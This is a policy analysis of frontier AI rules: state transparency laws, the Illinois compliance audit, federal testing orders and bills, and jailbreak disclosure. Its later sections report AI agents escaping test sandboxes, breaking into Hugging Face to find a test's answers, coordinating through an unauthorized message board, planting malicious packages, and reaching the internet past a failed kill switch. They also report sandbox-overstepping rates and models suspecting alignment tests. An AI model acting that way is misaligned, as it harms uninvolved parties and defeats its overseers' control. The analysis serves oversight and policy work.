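When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can contain these summaries. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires a public summary only where necessary to deal with a risk. The EU's AI Office receives the detailed results, but no agency automatically receives them under the state laws. State officials get only confidential, periodic summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally.

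Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. These rules are reasonable for withholding details of a working jailbreak. But a company might also try to classify an embarrassing attack success rate as a trade secret, and SB 53 doesn't require routine checks of redactions.

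The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule covers hiding a bad test result, but not failing to look for one. Suppose a developer announces that none of 500 public jailbreak prompts got its model to help with a biological weapon. The announcement would probably be misleading if it left out that the developer's own experts had broken the filters in six hours. If the developer had never hired the experts, the same announcement could be lawful.

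The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. By contrast, Kodama and Chen's summary of the EU's Code lists theft of weights among the breaches that developers must report within five days. Loss of control over a model also counts only if someone is hurt. Deception by a model counts without an injury, but only if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke this and materially increases catastrophic risk as a result. Discovering a universal jailbreak isn't an incident under any of the three laws.

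A company that operates in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline. The fines are unlikely to worry a large company much, although several violations could add up and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover.

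### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois law requires an "audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", rather than the "independent inspections of AI systems" described in the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The section covers frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and false statements. The auditor examines whether the company wrote the required documents, told the truth in them and did what it promised in its framework. The law doesn't require the auditor to attack the model, or even to use it.

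The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The company must hire an auditor every year, but the law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first results could arrive well into 2028 or later.

The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, and it doesn't need the state's approval for its choice, whereas financial authorities can reject a bank's testers. The law doesn't limit how many years in a row a company can use the same auditor. Like the EU's Code, it leaves unclear whether a firm that earns most of its income from one developer is independent enough.

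The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The company must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it published. To protect secrets, the company can make the auditor read documents on company premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions make leaks less likely but would also make it harder to recheck thousands of graded answers.

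The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls, including whether senior staff had enough authority to carry out the framework. It must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency by the same deadline. If those officials ask for access to the report, the company can still make the permitted redactions.

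### Auditing a process and attacking a model

Suppose a framework states that two employees will try 200 public jailbreak prompts before each release, and that the company will release the model if fewer than 5% succeed. The employees run the test, four prompts succeed, and the company publishes an attack success rate of 2%. The auditor checks the logs and finds that the company fully complied with its framework, even though an expert using an adaptive attack might jailbreak the model in ten minutes.

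Suppose another company promises 1,000 hours of attacks by outside experts, stops after 900 and fixes every flaw they found. Its auditor might have to report a material deviation, although this company's model is probably much harder to break than the first company's.

| Problem | Compliance audit | Attack on the model |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test it had promised | Should find it | Can't show it |
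| The published results don't match the records | Should find it | Can't show it directly |
| The company missed its own mark and released the model anyway | Should find it | Can't show it |
| The promised test was too easy | May ignore it | Can show it |
| The filters have an undiscovered weakness | Can't find it | May find it |

The top three problems are serious, and an outside attacker would have little chance of proving any of them. Published figures are more credible if an auditor has compared them with the logs. An audit could also help enforce a promise about the model itself. If a framework guaranteed that an expert would need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, the auditor would need evidence of how long experts had tried. But no law requires a company to make such a promise, and the auditor only has to recommend better ways of complying with the framework, not improvements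 to the framework itself.

A bank's attestation also certifies only a process, but it is worth more because European law prescribes how to carry out the attack. Illinois, by contrast, has created a way to check compliance without first defining a good test.

The audit standards are also undeveloped. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are normal in established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. The paper defines an audit as covering the developer's systems as well as its claims and practices. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited system audit to continuous verification that would work despite attempts to deceive the auditor. Illinois could make its audit much more informative by specifying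 a level and requiring the auditor to repeat some of the developer's attacks or commission new ones.

According to a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis, a draft of the state's SB 53 would have required annual outside compliance audits from 2030, but the final law left them out. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries now want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

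### Disclosure in SB 53's first year

Some system cards from 2026 disclose far more than SB 53 requires. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives success rates for several kinds of prompt injection, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports the processor time spent searching for universal jailbreaks. The law doesn't require either disclosure, so another company could omit both.

It is hard to know how much the law contributed to these disclosures. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Without a common format, the law does little to fix that.

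The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 review suggests that vague commitments remain a problem even at companies that disclose a lot. The institute praised Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework and OpenAI's strong external testing, but recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. SB 53 allows either kind, although outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has crossed a qualitative threshold.

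Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that SB 53 aligns only partially or vaguely with ten principles of AI governance. The analysis scores the law's text against principles Stanford chose, so it can't show how companies have behaved.

Official evidence will come slowly. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must publish anonymised, aggregated information about them each year from January 2027. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. All three states exempt the underlying incident reports from their public records laws, so the public may not be able to tell which companies had the incidents.

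Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents, which the narrow definition makes difficult. They treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice still to be made. California would probably need guidance, a court ruling or a new law to settle it, since SB 53 doesn't clearly give an agency the job. (Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers OpenAI, and another writer the Office of Emergency Services.)

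### Collecting evidence before setting standards

Singer and colleagues defend SB 53's approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting for better evidence could expose people to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom's expert group wrote after the 2024 veto, first outlined this "trust but verify" approach.

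The worry about early rules is well founded because fixed jailbreak tests have quickly gone out of date. But harm could come before the evidence is complete. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen says she wants safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

But an evidence-first law has to produce usable evidence, and legislators will learn little if each company counts successes in its own way. Uncertainty about how hard companies should test is a good reason not to fix a number of hours in a statute, but companies should still have to disclose how many hours they spent.

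Critics also object that each developer writes its own plan, runs its own tests, interprets the results and summarises them for the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without outside verification, officials may enforce the law only in egregious cases. It quotes the California report's view that "transparency alone is insufficient", because tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. Singer and colleagues reply that the approach also empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. SB 53 gives those bodies rather limited means to do so, since it doesn't authorise any of them to test a model or routinely demand the records behind a summary. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move towards independent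 verification, but the audit does much more to verify companies' compliance than their models' safety.

Opponents object that such laws slow AI development and favour companies that can afford lawyers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, worries about overregulation have led the federal government to oppose state rules for frontier AI. Compliance costs are a greater burden for smaller companies. If an audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.4% of a year's revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 0.01% from one earning $20 billion. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws.

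The revenue threshold exempts start-ups from most of these duties, but it also exempts a company earning $490 million whose model may be just as dangerous as a larger rival's. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. OpenAI may have done so because the duties cost little to meet, because it expects them to burden its competitors more, or because it prefers one set of rules to a different set in each state.

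Better reporting would cost developers little, because they already have most of the figures. From January 2027, New York's office could use its rulemaking power to require the same figures on attackers, hours, attempts and successes that the European Commission could already request. Companies would still choose their own tests, but a developer that had tested for only ten hours would have to disclose that.

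## The US federal government's withdrawn order, voluntary tests and new bills

In October 2023, before California, New York or Illinois passed these laws, President Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to give the federal government their red-team results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Federal testing has since been mostly voluntary, but three bills in Congress would make parts of it compulsory.

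### Executive Order 14110

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from companies to judge whether American industry can meet national defence needs. The order only demanded information. The act would have been a much weaker basis for banning a release.

The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold inspired the ones in later state bills, according to CSIS. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. California, New York and Illinois didn't copy the lower threshold, although a small specialised model could be dangerous too.

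Developers had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, who held the model weights, how they protected both, and how the model had done in red-team tests. NIST was supposed to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, developers had to report any red teaming they had done on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. In practice, developers could skip the tests, and one that had never attacked its biology safeguards had no results to report on them.

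In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter whether they were training such a model or planned to within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, including questions about red teaming. The bureau hadn't finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

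Little is known about what companies reported. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Act to make developers report safety test results, but it didn't publish the results. The Act also restricts the disclosure of confidential business information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reports were detailed enough to be useful or whether officials acted on any of them.

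### CAISI's unpublished evaluations

The US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up after Biden's order, survived the revocation and became CAISI in 2025. It had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. CSIS reports that CAISI had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI by June 2026. The agreements let it test models before release.

Tech Jack Solutions' *Trump Signs AI Cybersecurity Executive Order* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that developers hadn't yet released. The article attributes the figure to CAISI's director, Chris Fall, by way of Forbes, but it gets the date of Trump's order wrong, so the figure needs some caution. It also says the results aren't public.

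CAISI has published tests of agent hijacking and several reports on Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without an agreement. The public therefore knows more about CAISI's findings on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 than about its findings on most American models. xAI, now SpaceXAI, already had an agreement with CAISI when FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 in July. CAISI may not have tested that model's safeguards, or it may have warned the company and got no response, but only the company and the government know which happened.

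### The June 2026 order

Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's attitude to testing. After its restricted release in April 2026, the White House briefly considered government review of the most capable models. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, a draft order reportedly included a voluntary 90-day review, but the administration withdrew the order after David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", urged Trump to reconsider. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that Trump cancelled a May 21 signing event because he disliked the text, and later signed a revised version without a ceremony.

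Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is dated June 2. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

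The order wouldn't cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The benchmark measures capability, and the order doesn't mention attacks on safeguards. It also states that nothing in its section on testing authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalised the framework, but it didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't released the framework on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The NSA's deputy director wants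 access to "all" models but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training on them and lets the NSA draw on knowledge of real attacks that it couldn't share with a private tester. Secrecy about the rules is harder to defend, because the government could reveal the number of attempts, the kind of attacker and the list of participants without helping any hacker.

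### The restrictions on Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was meant for general use.

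The dispute was about those safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that all eight other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

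Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but its claim about the other models is specific enough for someone with Amazon's report to check. A capability test using the jailbreak, as recommended earlier for any successful attack, would show which account was closer to the truth. The government published neither such a test nor the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the directive's most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence.

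Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Also in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

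So the government had a voluntary testing policy but could also restrict a model when it disliked a test result. Conner's title calls this a "de facto" licensing system. Under such a system, a developer can't know in advance which jailbreak would lead to a restriction or what it would have to fix. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, similar to the Frontier Model Forum's proposal described earlier. One criterion in Anthropic's scale is how easily an attacker could find the technique. A published scale would at least give officials a standard to apply consistently.

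### Three bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already handles nuclear secrets. ObjectSecurity, which sells AI testing software, reports that the tests would have to match or surpass real jailbreak techniques, and that some could be classified. The department could also arrange outside assessments and "blind" evaluations. This bill sets the most demanding standard for attacks of the three.

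Senator Warner's bill, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. With the weights, testers could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and see what it can do. But the NSA would also hold another copy of the weights that a spy could steal. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could use an NSA "test-bed" to find out how the model might affect their own systems.

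Warner's bill covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. It has no computing threshold, so it would include a small but dangerous model that the other two bills would miss. But a new board would have to decide what performance counts, and the bill sets no deadline for that, so companies might not know at first whether they were covered.

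The federal bill closest to the state laws is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. According to PolicyRisk, a company would count as large if, over three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent $1 billion or more on developing AI. For "very large" developers, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. According to BillTrack50's summary, very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess, on a continuing basis, whether their frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks. That goes further than the Illinois audit, which a company can pass by following a weak plan.

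| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Warner's bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Energy Department, possibly with outside assessors | NSA and users of its test-bed | Developers, with outside auditors and verifiers checking their work |
| Attacker | At least as strong as real jailbreakers | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who sees results | Formal reports, not necessarily public | NSA, which sends the developer guidance | Public gets frameworks and release reports, Commerce Department gets incident reports |
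| Can a bad result block release? | Apparently not, if the developer cooperates | No, the guidance is voluntary | Only through an emergency order |
| Fines | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day | Up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

Suppose testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in a model due for release next week. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the finding would go into a report, but the developer could apparently still release the model if it had met its obligations to the programme. Under Warner's bill, the NSA could recommend a fix and the developer could ignore it. The daily fine is for failing to give access, and a company can avoid it by withdrawing the model and providing access within seven days of a notice.

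The jailbreak probably wouldn't be a reportable incident under the FRONTIER Act, because it was a weakness found in a test. Developers would have 72 hours to report incidents such as unauthorised access to weights or loss of control over a model. Unlike the state laws, the Act wouldn't require either of these to cause an injury. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model only after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the developer would get a fast hearing at which the government had to prove its case.

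Anthropic had no such public procedure in June. The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. That would make a repeat of the June directive harder to justify, although the government could argue that export controls serve another purpose. The bill's main weakness is that it gives the Commerce Department no money for the work and no power to demand documents after an incident.

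None of the bills was close to passing in September 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no later action in early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that no AI bill approved by a House committee had reached a vote of the full House.

### Barring state laws

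The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on June 4. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) adds that it would have written existing federal programmes into law. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the plan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI.

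This was a milder version of earlier efforts to limit state AI laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws but dropped it. That December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

The July bill would bar fewer kinds of state law. States could still protect consumers and children but couldn't set their own rules on risk transparency, audits or incident reports, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The ban seems to have no end date.

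A single national law has advantages, because companies sell the same model in every state and describing one test in three formats does not improve safety. But three states have already passed laws on frontier AI, and CSIS argues that their experiments should inform federal law instead of being treated as an obstacle. A three-year bar on state laws starting in January 2027 would have stopped New York's law on the day it took effect and delayed the first Illinois audits until at least 2030.

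The July bill's bar on state rules doesn't depend on the federal duties being in force, so a court could strike down the federal reporting rules and leave the states unable to replace them. Congress could avoid this by displacing each state duty only when an equivalent federal one is in force. It could also let states require more testing than the federal minimum.

### Voluntary access or compulsion

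CAISI's record is the best argument for voluntary testing. It got access to unreleased models from five major developers without a new law, and cooperation can produce more than a law would require. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its safeguards as well as its models, assign technical staff to work with them, and provide computing power. A company forced by law to grant access might provide only the model. Voluntary programmes can also adapt quickly to new attack methods.

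Developers decide whether to take part in voluntary testing and can leave at any time. The companies with the weakest safeguards have the most to lose from a test, so a voluntary programme is likely to miss some of the models that most need testing. Foreign developers have even less reason to join. Mandatory testing would apply to reluctant American companies and to foreign companies that sell their services in the United States, but not to someone who downloads open weights from abroad.

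How long a duty lasts depends more on its legal form than on whether it is compulsory. Biden's reporting duty was compulsory, but Trump ended it by revoking the executive order that created it. A president could end Trump's own framework the same way. Repealing a statute takes another act of Congress, although a hostile administration could still weaken it by not staffing the testing office.

The June restrictions also weaken the claim that voluntary testing spares companies from government control. Companies faced an unpublished standard and a sudden order, while the public learned almost nothing about how well the safeguards worked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence, but outsiders have to rely on that faith when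 they can't read the framework.

A statute could keep most of the benefits of cooperation while making access before release compulsory for every developer above a threshold, setting the grounds on which the government may delay a model, and requiring a public summary of each test. The NSA could still keep its questions classified, and companies could still offer more access than the law required. The statute would cause some delay. Warner's 21 days would be a substantial part of the ten weeks between Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, but developers could give access while they finished their own tests, so the release might not be delayed by the full 21 days.

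## OpenAI's containment failures and tests of developers' own security

The federal bills concentrate on testing models before release, but testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated computers and attacked another company. Outside researchers later traced two more incidents to OpenAI's agents, and a fourth followed on September 20.

| Incident | When it happened | Who traced it to OpenAI | When OpenAI's role became public |
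|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on RubyGems | May 11 | Outside researchers | September 11 |
| Use of disused wikis | By early September | Outside researchers, confirmed by OpenAI | Early September |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | Began July 10, contained by July 16 | OpenAI, on July 20 | July 21 |
| Research model reached the internet | September 20 | OpenAI | By September 27 |

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

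While taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They had inferred that it might hold the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide their abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which some customers could already use, also took part.

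*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the security team repaired a service that the agents had overloaded, and the tests resumed before those in charge understood that the agents had been cooperating. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, 54 days after an agent first got online without permission.

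Hugging Face detected the attack first. It told the local police before it knew who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), and announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

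It is less clear when regulators found out. Neither the first public statement from OpenAI (2026), on July 21, nor the August 26 account gives a date when the company told a regulator. Booth reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the breach, because the state laws on frontier AI cover only far more serious incidents. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have required disclosure. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the AI Act did require OpenAI to report the breach, but that developers may not have to report future ones. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI.

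### RubyGems and the wikis

RubyGems distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. On May 11, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to it, and its maintainers suspended new registrations. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that the agents were OpenAI's. The agents had tried to steal users' access keys, though the researchers don't know whether they succeeded.

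The researchers could examine only the public packages, not OpenAI's records. Many packages had "oai" in their name or author details. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the similarity to another case more convincing. A week earlier, Kitts and colleagues and a fourth researcher had described agents misusing disused wikis, which they call the "German Wiki Incident". OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. It was still investigating the RubyGems report on September 15, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*.

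Kitts and colleagues report that OpenAI hadn't told RubyGems about its role. Willison sees two possible explanations if they are right about the agents: OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own logs, even after investigating the Hugging Face breach, or it knew about the attack and kept quiet.

A reporting deadline solves only the second problem. The EU's deadlines start when a developer learns that its model was involved, so they never start for a company that never searches its logs. The law should also require developers to keep records of what their agents do on other people's systems and to search those records when someone reports an attack. OpenAI now maintains a public page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which describes the July breach as the most severe case the company has found so far.

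### The September escape

The September incident did much less damage, but it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, announced tighter security for the company's research systems. OpenAI also paused some training so that it could attack those systems itself and look for weaknesses.

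About a month later, a research model in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it could confirm that it had closed the gap and run its own attacks on the system again.

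### Why the duty to test should include containment

OpenAI had tested the July environment beforehand and still called it "highly isolated" in its first statement. A law that only required developers to test their containment would therefore have changed nothing.

The attackers in such a test must be at least as capable and persistent as the models that the barriers are meant to contain, and they need hard tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. A containment test that used only solvable tasks would probably have missed most of this behaviour. Testers should therefore include impossible tasks and give the agents a long time to work on them.

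Developers already have good reasons to prevent escapes. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run at considerable cost, though no law required it to. But the delay came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which had no say in the test and had to clean up its own servers. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests, so the risk isn't limited to OpenAI.

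Another reason for a legal duty is that a good capability test removes a model's refusals, so laws that demand more of these tests will lead companies to run dangerous models with fewer safeguards more often. Legislators who require the tests should also require barriers strong enough to contain the models. According to Booth, no law governed the security of models that companies use internally. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to guard against a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company, but none of the July agents needed to do that to cause harm.

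Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Booth that even the best containment may eventually fail. That is a reason to test detection as well as barriers. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on the July tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

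### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, as Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI has its strongest models continually attack the barriers to test them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents findings from this work under three headings: leaving the virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet, and communicating between tasks that should be isolated. This is a better test than the one OpenAI relied on in July because the attackers are similar to the models OpenAI needs to contain.

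OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or program orders the halt. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and OpenAI didn't begin stopping the test runs until July 19, after Hugging Face had itself contained the attack. A faster switch would have made almost no difference. After the breach, OpenAI told its staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. That rule addresses the mistake of June 27 more directly than a faster switch would. A regulator should ask for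 the whole time from escape to halt. An outside tester could measure it by staging a harmless escape without warning the staff on duty, much as banks' testers keep their attacks secret from the defenders.

OpenAI also wants safety documentation to be required before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Even an imperfect safety case helps testers, because it lists the assumptions that safety depends on. September's safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, so testers would have known to attack that barrier first.

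### Whether a model tries to escape

OpenAI's attacks on its own barriers measure whether a model that is told to escape can do it. Anthropic has published figures on a different question, which is whether a model oversteps its limits without being told to. It put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment) and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security gave these results in November 2026, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*:

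| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from Mythos 5 is large, but 3.1% is still high for a company that runs many agents. A thousand such scenarios would produce about 31 breaches. Most real sandboxes should be stronger than this one, so the figure can't predict the number of actual escapes. The figure may also be too low, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary work. The UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

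A developer should publish test results for both the model's behavior and the sandbox's security. A well-behaved model in a weak sandbox could become dangerous after more training. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded agents for cheating and probing their surroundings, and that the agents did this more often as the run went on. A badly behaved model is risky even in a strong sandbox, since it may keep trying to escape until it succeeds.

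### Theft of model weights

An escaped model can do harm while it stays free, but a thief who copies the weights can use the model indefinitely. The most widely used scale for protection against theft comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
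|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agency, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

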